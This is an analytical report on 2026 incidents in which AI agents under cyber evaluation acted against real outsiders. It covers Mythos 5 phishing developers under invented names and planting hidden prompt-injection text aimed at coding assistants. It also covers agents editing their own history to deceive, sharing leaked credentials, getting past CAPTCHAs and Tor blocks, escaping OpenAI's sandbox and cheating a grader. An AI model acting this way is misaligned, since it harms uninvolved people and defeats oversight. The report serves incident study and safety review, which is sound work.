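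Demir told Reuters that the replies made him "second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He assumed he was arguing with a human hacker. He ran the code in an isolated environment and evaluated it with help from Claude, a chatbot made by Mythos 5's developer, Anthropic, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). This confirmed his suspicion.

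Mythos 5 then edited its earlier posts, rewrote the history of its proposed change, and said the malicious code was an accidental leftover from private testing. iTnews reported that the agent claimed to have fixed the mistake but had replaced the hidden code with a new version. Gooding counts three versions in all. The agent also considered starting again under a new identity.

Demir's public warning led Mythos 5 to change its tactics, but it kept pursuing its goal. The maintainer rejected the proposed change "for security reasons" and closed it, but this didn't stop Mythos 5. Digital Health Insights' *An AI agent faked identities and doctored its own history* (2026) reports that the agent kept trying to manipulate the developers until it ran out of tokens.

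AISI first credited a human maintainer with catching the code. Reuters later gave much of the credit to Demir, who had no responsibility for the project and came across the change by chance, so the outcome looks luckier than it did at first. The maintainer might have rejected the change anyway, but without Demir, the only comments on it could have come from the agent's own accounts.

Piergiorgio Ladisa, a security researcher, told Reuters that hackers had tried at least once before to trick an open-source maintainer into accepting malicious code, and warned that agents could make such attempts on a much larger scale. Mythos 5 was persistent and fairly convincing, but it showed poor judgement by spending many hours attacking a project unrelated to the network it was supposed to enter.

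### Messages to the developers and instructions for AI tools

The agent also emailed the two developers under invented names and sent five transfers through a file-transfer service. Two of the transfers carried malware. In the other three, the agent urged the maintainer to accept the change and release it. SC Media reports that the agent was trying to get GitHub login details so that it could approve the change itself.

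This is spear-phishing, in which an attacker writes a deceptive message for a particular person. Mythos 5 made some effort to tailor its messages. It signed one with a Danish name to seem more credible to a Danish-speaking maintainer, according to *AI Security Incident Case* (2026), a summary by the security company NSFOCUS.

AISI had never seen a model aim this kind of deception at real people. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* notes that earlier cases of AI deception documented by METR targeted automated graders. Deceiving a developer can give the attacker control of that person's computer, rather than just making a test result wrong. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agent had gone beyond autonomous hacking to "interactive deception".

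Mythos 5 also tried to use other AI systems against the maintainer. Many programmers have coding assistants that can read bug reports and act on them. The agent posted a bug report on myPhotos, another of the maintainer's projects, with hidden text that a person viewing the page would not see but an assistant could read. The text told the assistant to download and run the agent's code. This was a prompt injection, a kind of attack that Mythos 5 had resisted well in Anthropic's tests before release.

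The hidden text addressed the coding tools Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Cursor by name. Mythos 5 had some reason to expect this to work, because the maintainer used Claude Code. The agent had planned its code change as a fallback in case no assistant responded, and it had already posted instructions of this kind when it submitted the change. It also left a fake automated message for the next AI agent, stating that the change had been approved and was waiting to be merged into the project.

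No coding assistant is known to have followed the instructions. The myNetwork maintainer refused the malicious code, but a maintainer who had let an assistant run commands without asking might not have had the chance.

### Accounts and files that later agents reused

A separate Mythos 5 run left much more material on GitHub. Chaos Labs counts 145 repositories (storage areas for software projects), 33 software releases, four public text snippets and four organisation accounts. Some of the repositories contained malicious code.

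This agent also made an access key to its GitHub account public, and reports differ on why. Gooding writes that it put the key online so that its malware could communicate through GitHub. iTnews reports that it deliberately leaked its login details so that other agents could find and use them. The agent may have had both purposes, or may have thought of sharing the account only later. Agents in other runs found the key and took control of the account.

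The agents used one repository as a message board. According to The Record, one agent wrote rules asking the others to share any solutions they found and explaining how to avoid using up the account's allowance of automated requests. GitHub later suspended the account, and Mythos 5 posed as a human to appeal the suspension.

AISI had not expected agents in isolated runs to find each other. This is less surprising in hindsight, because the agents had similar tasks and were searching the same public website, where one could easily find what another had left.

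Chaos Labs calls the agents a "swarm", although the same article criticises alarming accounts of AI swarms. According to the published details, the agents left each other notes and reused each other's accounts, which is looser coordination than the joint planning the word suggests. The sharing was still a serious problem for the test, because an agent could begin with access it had not obtained itself.

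Several of the remaining Mythos 5 actions, though out of scope, were much less serious than spending hours deceiving a stranger. They included sharing GitHub accounts between agents and making hacking tools on the test machines reachable from the public internet.

### The GPT-5.6 Sol run

One of the agents that found the shared key was GPT-5.6 Sol. It used the account it had inherited and registered with six outside companies that provide internet addressing and relay services. In the process, it got past four CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. It then made a malicious server on its own machine reachable from the internet.

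Sol had built the server to exploit a known flaw in software on the simulated target. The attack failed because no real system would have contacted the server with the settings it had. NSFOCUS adds that there is no evidence any outside system contacted it, and that the set-up was gone once the evaluation ended.

The Sol run fits poorly with AISI's public summary, which describes all ten runs as targeting real people and organisations. Sol was still trying to attack the simulated network, which it was allowed to do. It went out of scope by getting past outside companies' sign-up checks, using another agent's account, and placing an attack tool where outsiders could have reached it. There is no report that it tried to deceive a particular person or get malicious code into anyone's software.

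### Effects outside the test

AISI has found no real-world harm from the agents' actions, but some had effects outside the test. In two known cases, malicious code from Mythos 5 ran on other people's systems.

One was Demir's. He opened the code from the planted bug report inside a container, which limits what a program can reach. The agent briefly had full control inside the container, where it looked around, tried to make its access last, and watched for GitHub login details. It obtained none, and AISI found no evidence that it got out of the container. If Demir had run the code directly on his computer, the agent might have reached his files and accounts.

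In the other case, code from the run that created 145 repositories executed in at least 53 containers belonging to Dependabot, a GitHub service that helps programmers update the outside software their projects use. Dependabot routinely runs untrusted code and uses containers for that reason. AISI found no escape from the containers and no compromise of GitHub's underlying systems.

The agents also caused smaller problems. GitHub had to deal with fake accounts and malicious files, and Demir and the maintainer spent time on a dispute that an AI agent had manufactured. AISI's finding of no harm is reasonable if harm means stolen data or damaged systems, but harder to accept if it includes deceiving people who never agreed to take part in a test.

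The finding also depends partly on missing information. AISI has no evidence that either developer's computer was affected, but it could not establish whether the developers opened the five file transfers, two of which contained malware.

The outcome could have been worse if the maintainer had accepted the proposed change. Chaos Labs said earlier versions of the hidden code could have compromised developers or users who ran it. The final version would not have worked outside the simulated network because it relied on an address inside that network.

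The attack would probably have had few victims at first, because the maintainer's releases had few downloads. Järviniemi and colleagues list the low download count among the details that Mythos 5 later cited as signs of a staged project. A similar attack on widely used software would have put many more people at risk, though such a project might also have had more reviewers. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

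### How often agents went out of scope

The table shows the share of runs with at least one unsanctioned action. The 95% intervals give the range of underlying rates reasonably consistent with each result. They are calculated with Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

| Model | Runs out of scope | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | About 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | About 0.5% to 15% |
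| Five other models combined | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to about 8% |

The intervals for Mythos 5 and Sol overlap slightly, but the difference is unlikely to be pure chance. If both models had the same underlying rate, a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

These calculations assume that the runs were independent and under the same conditions, which was not true in July. Sol's only out-of-scope run used an account that a Mythos 5 agent had created. Without that account, Sol might have opened its own, or it might have stayed in scope in all 35 runs, which would give an interval of 0% to about 10%.

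The Mythos 5 rate may also include runs that went out of scope only because the agents found material left by another run. If that happened in three of the nine out-of-scope runs, only six of the 43 runs, or 14%, would have gone out of scope on their own. AISI's public summary does not give the actual number, which could be higher or lower than three.

Faulty prompts make the rates even harder to interpret. According to Gooding, the prompts in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs wrongly put the intended entry point out of scope. To estimate how Mythos 5 behaves when a task is properly specified, AISI would have to exclude every run with a faulty prompt, including runs where the agent stayed within its limits. Removing only the two serious runs from the nine would make the model look better than the evidence justifies. The corrected rate would probably not be zero, because the faulty prompts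 do not explain all of the unsanctioned actions.

The number of actions is an even worse basis for a rate, because Mythos 5's 17 actions were not all independent evidence about the model. No single run produced most of the 19 actions, although AISI says they came "primarily" from one line of activity. Sol took two, and the eight Mythos 5 runs other than the main one must each have included at least one, which leaves at most nine for the main run. The "line of activity" may have extended across connected runs, or AISI may have been thinking of how serious the actions were.

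The 21% figure counts minor and serious conduct equally, so it doesn't measure how often agents attacked strangers. The sustained campaign against the open-source developers happened in one of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about 2%, with an interval of roughly 0.4% to 12%. The agent in these runs had a difficult hacking task, no cyber classifiers and open internet access, so this rate doesn't predict how often Mythos 5 would do the same in ordinary work.

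## How the activity was detected, stopped and disclosed

AISI first learned what its agents were doing on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor. By then the activity was in at least its third day. AISI ended the runs within about an hour of the alert and published its account a week later.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | First unsanctioned action |
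| 27 July, about 2.30 am | Latest possible start of the main Mythos 5 run |
| 28 July, morning | Alert; AISI finds the malicious code, declares an incident, ends all runs and isolates the machines |
| 28 July, by the afternoon | AISI withdraws internal access to the models involved |
| 28 July to 4 August | AISI reviews the 122 runs and contacts GitHub |
| 4 August | AISI publishes a blog post and a technical report |
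| 23 October | AISI publishes its alignment investigation |

The start time for the main run is calculated by subtracting its length, 34.5 hours, from about 1 pm on 28 July, when AISI had ended every run at the latest.

### How long the activity went unseen

AISI has not given a time for the first action on 25 July, and says in its post only that the alert came in the "morning" of 28 July. AISI therefore missed the activity for between about two and three and a half days. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* gives the start as 26 July, which would reduce the maximum to two and a half days. But the technical report, as Willison quotes it, also gives 25 July, and AISI had the records.

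The agents were allowed to use the internet, so ordinary web traffic gave the security team little reason for concern. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky hacky* explains that Tor looked odd because an agent with a legitimate connection shouldn't need to disguise it. Mythos 5 was using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. GitHub responded to the Tor connection with a CAPTCHA, and the agent switched to a different intermediary to create its accounts, according to *Not an Isolated Case* (Pignati, 2026), in which a researcher at the security company NeuralTrust summarises the technical report.

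If the agent had chosen the other intermediary first, the alert might therefore have come later or not at all. AISI has not described any earlier alert from the other nine runs, although the agent in one of them created 145 GitHub repositories during the same few days.

People outside AISI almost certainly noticed something before AISI did. The agent's long public dispute with Demir must have happened before AISI ended the runs, and it is unlikely to have fitted into the hour after the alert. An agent also appealed against GitHub's suspension of an account, so GitHub must have suspended it while that agent was still running. But Demir thought he was dealing with a human hacker, so he had no reason to contact a British government body.

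AISI had no live check on the agents' actions. According to Pignati, AISI considers such checks difficult in cyber tests because permitted and unpermitted actions both look like hacking from the outside. That is a fair point about a scan of an unfamiliar computer, for example, but it is less convincing for what happened in July. Pignati writes that an agent could solve both ranges without using the open internet, so no intended solution required it to open a GitHub account or email a stranger.

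### The response on 28 July

The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and quickly found the malicious change it had proposed on GitHub. AISI then declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models.

AISI says it terminated all the runs and isolated the relevant machines within one hour of the alert. Pignati, working from the technical report, also gives roughly an hour, and lists withdrawing model access as a separate step, completed across the whole organisation by that afternoon.

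Staff responded in an hour, which is a good time for an incident they had not planned for, but they took much longer to notice the activity. Cutting off the models was sensible because AISI did not yet know whether agents in its other evaluations were doing the same thing.

The shutdown may not have interrupted the main attack. Digital Health Insights reported that the Mythos 5 agent kept going until it ran out of tokens. If so, that agent finished its run and AISI stopped only the others. Stopping them still mattered because any of them could have found the shared GitHub account and continued from there.

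Ending the runs did not remove the fake accounts and malicious files from GitHub, and the emails had already reached the developers.

### Reviewing the transcripts

Over the following hours and days, AISI reviewed all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert analysis to check whether unsanctioned actions had occurred outside the run that set off the alert. The records contained 212,840 messages, according to Chaos Labs, or an average of about 1,700 per run. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs.

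Accounts differ on how many of the messages people read. Chaos Labs describes automated screening followed by manual analysis, while Pignati writes that researchers manually reviewed all 122 runs and more than 212,000 messages. At ten seconds per message, reading everything would take about 590 hours, or a working week for 15 people. AISI had enough technical staff to do this before publication on 4 August, but only by skimming. More likely, software picked out suspicious passages, and people read those closely along with enough of each run to understand them.

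This method is better at finding conduct that resembles what the reviewers already know about than conduct nobody has thought of. After the first discovery, for example, AISI could search every run for GitHub accounts, outgoing emails and relay services. The agent's own reasoning can also mislead an automated scan. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's separate testing incidents in which the company's monitor, which checks records afterwards, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 because it would have accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that its actions were justified. The 19 actions are therefore probably a minimum, although AISI is unlikely to have missed another campaign as long and as public as the main one.

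AISI also began to recheck older evaluations, because open internet access had been standard in its cyber tests and an earlier agent that avoided Tor might have acted against outsiders without setting off an alarm. By 11 August, AISI had rescanned about 40,000 past runs containing four million messages, according to Pignati. The runs averaged about 100 messages each, so most were probably much shorter than the July runs and gave the agent less time to stray. But with so many messages in total, AISI had to rely much more heavily on the automated scan.

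### Clean-up and notices

Before publishing anything, AISI told GitHub about the agents' activity. The two organisations removed the material the agents had left behind and notified the GitHub users the agents had interacted with. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the cleanup included suspending an account. AISI also contacted other affected parties, which its post does not name, and informed Anthropic and OpenAI.

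AISI's post gives no dates for these notices. The dates matter most for the two developers who had received files from Mythos 5, some of them malicious. A developer told on 3 August instead of 28 July would have had nearly a week longer to open the files before being warned.

Removing the material was the right decision, because other people or their coding assistants could have run the malicious code. But outsiders now have to rely mainly on AISI's records, or on any copies that other people kept, to check exactly what the agents posted.

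Lowenstein Sandler warns that other organisations may have no comparable process for telling third parties what an agent has done. Disclosure was easier for AISI because most of the activity was on one large platform, which could identify and contact the affected users. If the agents had spread it across dozens of small websites, AISI would have had to find each operator, and some might not have replied.

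### Publication and the independent review

AISI published a blog post and a 35-page technical report on 4 August, seven days after the alert. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the power of the developers' new tools. This is hard to believe of AISI, which does not sell the models and listed its own mistakes in the report. According to Pignati, AISI regards disclosure as part of the remedy because other evaluators test under similar conditions and could have the same problem.

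The post discloses the missing monitoring and the unrestricted internet access. Its wording is more generous to AISI where it describes the test as "controlled" and credits AISI's "own procedures" with identifying the behaviour. Those procedures did identify it, but they were general security procedures and did so days late.

The detailed investigations so far have come from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which built Mythos 5 and published its own analysis. Both have a stake in the result. They shared their findings for the investigation that AISI released on 23 October, and agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts while a larger group worked from redacted versions. This arrangement let each organisation check the other's reading of what Mythos 5 did, but it is less useful for deciding whether AISI should have noticed sooner, which was outside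 the October report's scope.

AISI announced on 4 August that it intended to work with METR on a third-party review, and that they were still settling its scope. More than eleven weeks later, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that AISI was sharing the transcripts and "relevant access" with METR for the review. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published the review, and there is no public statement of its final scope.

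METR has moved faster in another case. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a brief investigation of OpenAI's July incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigation, which Järviniemi and colleagues cite, came out about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The AISI review may be more thorough, which could explain some of the difference, but AISI's account of its own conduct has gone four months without a published outside check.

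The review's usefulness will depend on which records METR receives. If it receives only the transcript of the main run, it can give a second opinion on Mythos 5's reasoning, which AISI and Anthropic have already studied in detail. To assess how AISI handled the incident, METR would need the records of all 122 runs, the security logs from 25 July onwards and the dates on which AISI notified people. It could then check whether the count of 19 is right and whether the logs contained an earlier warning sign.

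### How each layer of containment performed

The sandbox held, and AISI's other systems were unaffected. But no agent tried to break out, so the July test provided little evidence of the sandbox's strength. The agents had little reason to try because they already had internet access.

The network setup gave outsiders almost no protection, since outgoing connections were open and relay services bypassed the limit on incoming ones. The open outgoing connections also undermined the separation between runs, because agents on separate virtual machines could all reach GitHub.

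AISI's monitoring caught the Tor connection, but only after 19 known actions had taken place, including the most important ones. Without that alert, the remaining agents would have carried on, and AISI might not have looked at the transcripts for some time.

Alignment training was only partly effective. Most runs stayed within scope, and Risky Bulletin, citing the technical report, reports that Mythos 5 sometimes held back. For instance, it stopped itself from attacking PyPI, the main public library of Python software. An attack there could have affected far more people than one on a small network scanner. But Mythos 5 also spent hours trying to deceive the scanner's maintainer, so its restraint was too inconsistent to count as containment.

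Other organisations' defences did more to limit the agents. GitHub's hold on first-time contributors slowed the malicious change, and its sign-up checks blocked several attempts to create more accounts, according to Pignati. Mythos 5 still obtained the accounts it needed. The containers that Dependabot and Demir used were more effective and, as far as AISI could tell, kept the agents' code inside.

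In the most serious case, Demir, who recognised the malware, and the maintainer, who refused it, were the last safeguard. Neither had agreed to take part in the test. If the maintainer had accepted the change when it first arrived, the malware could have gone out in a new release before anyone at AISI knew it existed.

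## What caused it, and how other testing incidents compare

AISI says the agents went out of scope because they were trying to finish the task. Its August post listed several contributing factors: the agents' persistence, a hard task that sometimes looked impossible, open internet access, no monitoring built for the test, and no instructions about using the internet. Its technical report also lists the disabled classifiers as a possible factor, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*.

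Some of these factors help explain why an agent left the simulated network, while others explain only why it could carry on for so long afterwards.

### The causes AISI named

Mythos 5 was persistent, but that doesn't explain its choice of target, because an equally persistent agent could have spent all 34.5 hours on the simulated network. A reader who summarised the technical report in a comment on Schneier's blog counted seven unsanctioned actions in the main run alone. AISI had encouraged persistence by telling the agents not to give up, which was reasonable because an agent that quits early will look less capable than it is.

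In a comment, AISI said it thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more "creative" and more transgressive solutions. The July runs fit this explanation. According to the same comment, Mythos 5 did not capture the flag in any run where it took unsanctioned actions, and an agent that finds the intended route does not need to look for another.

Faulty prompts cannot be the only cause, because some agents went out of scope even with correct instructions. The difficulty of the range could still have contributed in those cases, since a correct prompt doesn't make a hard range easier. Both of the most serious Mythos 5 runs had faulty prompts, so the prompts may also have made the agents' conduct worse.

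OpenAI has stronger evidence that difficulty matters. In July, its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while working on a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board during the incident. Some imbalance would be expected, since agents that had solved their tasks needed less help, but this imbalance is very large.

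Without internet access, the agents could not have reached any outsiders. AISI has admitted that it should have reconsidered this access sooner, and it had new reason to do so in the days before the agents' first unsanctioned actions on 25 July. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing its own tests and stopped all its cyber evaluations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

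AISI may not have known about Anthropic's findings, which Anthropic did not publish until 30 July, but OpenAI's disclosure had already been public for four days. AISI may have read that disclosure only as a warning about weak sandboxes, though it was also one about what agents do once they are online.

The lack of live monitoring explains why the activity lasted, but not why it started. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called it the common failure in the summer's incidents. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, but did not run them on ExploitGym. It later found that the current version of those monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. With similar monitoring,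 AISI might have stopped the main Mythos 5 run while the agent was still setting up fake accounts.

AISI meant the agents to attack only the simulated networks, but did not tell them what they were allowed to do on the internet. According to OpenAI, AISI counted GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions as unsanctioned because they involved real outside accounts and services and the task did not require them. An explicit rule could well have prevented these actions, since an agent might reasonably think it was allowed to sign up for a relay service. It seems less likely that Mythos 5 needed a rule against deceiving strangers, unless it thought they were fictional. AISI left that question open in August, and Järviniemi and colleagues later investigated it.

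The Hugging Face incident provides mixed evidence about how much instructions help. One agent noted in its reasoning that its task covered an assigned target and not Hugging Face. It paused, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. But OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software. OpenAI reported their combined effect, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the prompt.

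Disabling the classifiers also contributed. Anthropic later assessed its own incidents and found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three it had studied in depth. But the same classifiers would have blocked much of the hacking AISI wanted to measure, so AISI could not have run this test with them on. That made the other safeguards more important.

All seven models had open internet access and no live monitoring, but Mythos 5 went out of scope much more often than Sol, and the other five never did. AISI's set-up therefore does not explain the difference, though those five had few runs each and the runs could affect one another. Mythos 5 was also unusually willing to act against outsiders in Anthropic's later simulations, so the model itself was probably part of the cause.

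### Whether AISI should have been surprised

Willison thought AISI should have expected trouble from agents with no network restrictions and no classifiers. A few days before AISI published its report, he had responded to Anthropic's incidents by calling such tests "a spectacularly risky business" (Willison, 2026, *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"*).

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, made a similar point to Scientific American: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell argues that describing this as AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions that made it possible. Mitchell attributes the behaviour to reward hacking, in which a system achieves its stated goal in a way its designers did not intend. Schneier calls it "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted exactly as worded.

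These critics are right that AISI should have foreseen attacks on outsiders, especially after its own agent had tried to break into its evaluation system through an outside service. But the set-up did not make such attacks inevitable, since Mythos 5 had the same internet access in all 43 of its runs and stayed in scope in 34 of them.

In its original post, AISI acknowledged that the behaviour went further than it anticipated, and called it "possible, sustained, and new". It also said that it had never seen deception this severe "targeted at a real person, unprompted, in the real world", Out-Law reports. The hacking was prompted, since AISI had told the agent to break into a network and keep trying, but AISI had not told it to invent people or lie to a student.

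The claim that this was new holds up fairly well against the other known incidents from 2026. During the Hugging Face incident, one OpenAI agent asked the other agents to consent to its sending a polite email to a dataset's owner, but the idea was rejected, partly because it would be social engineering. Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents in any of its four incidents, one of which involved Mythos 5, whereas Mythos 5 did both in AISI's test.

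Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, told Scientific American that AISI's experiment was "good science and reasonable practice", but that it should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start. He took the agents' conduct more seriously than Mitchell did. Several developers' models had chosen unauthorised routes, even though the developers have a huge financial incentive to prevent this. If he is right that the problem is hard to fix, clearer instructions will reduce it but won't eliminate it.

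Out-Law links the suspicion of a publicity stunt to the disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI, not to AISI's report. In July, for example, the writer Martin Alderson asked in a headline whether the Hugging Face incident was "a very bad marketing stunt".

The way the incidents became public makes this unlikely. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Meta confirmed its incident after a news report, and Google did not disclose its three until a newspaper asked. A company may still benefit if people think its models are frighteningly capable, but Anthropic's account seems unlikely to give that impression, since it describes Claude getting in through weak passwords and other basic techniques.

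### OpenAI's sealed sandbox

OpenAI had meant to keep its agents off the internet. Their sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and the agents got online by exploiting previously unknown flaws in it. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never intended to release. Sol agents played a smaller part.

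The agents were looking for ways to pass the test. On 9 July, one of them took over an outside application on the cloud platform Modal to look for an ExploitGym solution. Over the next few days, agents moved on to Hugging Face. Most had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but had read online that the grader also checked whether they had obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the agents gained nothing from the intrusion.

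This incident did more damage than AISI's. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

The incidents had some close similarities. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but used the package service as a message board, much as AISI's agents used GitHub. Some also held back, including one that called the attack on Hugging Face "clearly unethical" and refused to join in.

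A sealed sandbox gives a tester more chances to notice a problem, because an agent has to break something to get out. OpenAI missed several of these chances. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the package service and caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, but the people leading the response did not know how significant the message board was. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the cyber tests. By 8 July, the agents had a new board and were online again.

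Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. An OpenAI alert on 19 July led to an investigation, which found a day later that OpenAI's own agents had caused the intrusion. The alert came 10 days after the takeover of the Modal application and 54 days after an agent first reached the internet.

### Unintended access at Irregular

The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, and a separate one at OpenAI, had a simpler cause. The models had internet access by mistake during tests that Irregular had built or was running. Irregular emphasised that this was not a "sandbox escape", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point.

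Anthropic has found four incidents, each involving a different Claude model:

- In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the Python software library. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get into its database.
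- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

The PyPI case contrasts with AISI's test, in which Mythos 5 reportedly stopped itself from attacking the same library. Its restraint in one test was therefore a poor predictor of its behavior in another.

In all four incidents, the prompt incorrectly stated that Claude had no internet access, and it did not specify which systems were in scope. The error about internet access gave the models some reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After studying the models' reasoning and rerunning parts of the transcripts, it changed its mind and concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that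 suited their task. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

In OpenAI's incident at Irregular, which was similar to the one with Opus 4.7, the model attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. It got in through a basic security flaw.

Meta disclosed much less. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called the company's statement brief and vague. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reported, citing sources, that Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026).

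The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta that "misconfigurations" with testing partners were unacceptable when the stakes were so high. The letter also refers to the models' "successful efforts" to gain unauthorised internet access, which fits OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face better than Meta's model. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the OpenAI incident from the Meta and Anthropic incidents, which it attributes to configuration errors.

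*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May. It guessed passwords in one case and used login details from a public repository in the other two. Google said the model stopped each time it determined that the company was real. Google knew about the incidents in July but did not think they warranted disclosure, because the model had stopped and done no harm. It confirmed them only in September, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Stopping was the right response, but Gemini had already entered systems it had no permission to use.

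Coincidental names contributed to several of these incidents. The fictional target had a real namesake in the Opus 4.7 case, in OpenAI's case at Irregular and in Google's. A chance match also led Mythos 5 to the open-source project in AISI's test, though AISI did not list this as a cause in its post. Testers could easily check invented names against real companies and websites, but could not rule out every partial match on a site as large as GitHub.

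### Anthropic's transcript searches

There is no sign that anyone caught the Irregular incidents as they happened. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July seems to have led to the discovery of most of these cases. It prompted Anthropic to search its records, where it found three incidents by 24 July. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about the separate incident two days later. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that all the relevant developers had received notice by the end of the month.

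Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and missed some. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR's independent investigation. The missed transcripts included the January incident.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Relying on Claude to find misconduct by Claude is a little uncomfortable, but the search found every known case again, which is some evidence that it can detect incidents this serious.

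The first search found serious incidents in six runs, or about one in 23,500, whereas about one in 12 of AISI's runs went out of scope. This roughly 2,000-fold difference doesn't measure the effect of deliberate internet access, because Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have got online, whether or not it did. Anthropic was also looking for break-ins, while AISI's count includes minor actions such as sharing an account.

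### Intended and unintended access compared

The table compares the incidents by how the agents got online and how long the activity went unnoticed.

| Incident | Did the tester intend internet access? | What the agent was told | Who noticed | Time until noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Yes | Which networks to attack and which to avoid, but no rules for the internet | AISI's general security monitoring | About 2 to 3.5 days |
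| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No | To attack an assigned piece of software | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security monitoring | 10 days from the Modal takeover to OpenAI's alert |
| Anthropic, three incidents | No | That it was in a simulation with no internet access | Anthropic, in its first transcript search | Up to about 3 months |
| Anthropic, January incident | No | That it had no internet access | Anthropic, while preparing transcripts for METR | About 7 months |
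| OpenAI at Irregular | No | That it had no internet access | Irregular notified OpenAI | Not disclosed |
| Meta | No | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Google | No | To retrieve information from a fictional company's software | Irregular notified the developers | About 2 to 3 months |

Only AISI had intended its agents to have open internet access. *Deviant Machines* (2026), an academic comparison of the year's incidents, also describes the access and the disabled classifiers as deliberate. But agents reached outsiders in every case, including those where testers had not intended to give them open access. A tester who decides to keep agents offline can still make a configuration error or overlook a flaw in the sandbox.

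Deliberate access made contact much easier. OpenAI's agents had to find and combine several unknown flaws, and lost their connection when OpenAI rebuilt the package service. AISI's agents had a working connection from the start of every run. The agents at Irregular also had an easy route out, but only because of a mistake. Checking the connection before the test could have revealed that mistake, but at AISI it would have shown everything working as planned.

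Anthropic had wrongly told its agents that they were offline. AISI had not, so its agents had no false statement to reconcile with finding a real website. Mythos 5 still treated two developers unconnected to the test as part of the exercise. A false statement about internet access may make this mistake more likely, but an agent can make it without one.

AISI also noticed its incident sooner than the other testers noticed theirs. This is weak evidence that its monitoring was better, because AISI had only 122 runs to watch and the alert depended on an agent using Tor.

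Another OpenAI case involved partial internet access. Willison describes a report, published in September by four outside researchers, about OpenAI agents working on a web research task with supposedly controlled access. The agents discovered that they could edit public wikis and spent weeks using them to exchange thousands of messages about the task. They did not need to break out of a sandbox, because their permitted access already let them write to other people's websites.

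## Experiments on whether the model understood that its targets were real

Axios reported that in August AISI was not yet sure when Mythos 5 "understood it was taking real world action", or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. The agent had called the developers "personas", so it might have been wrong about who they were.

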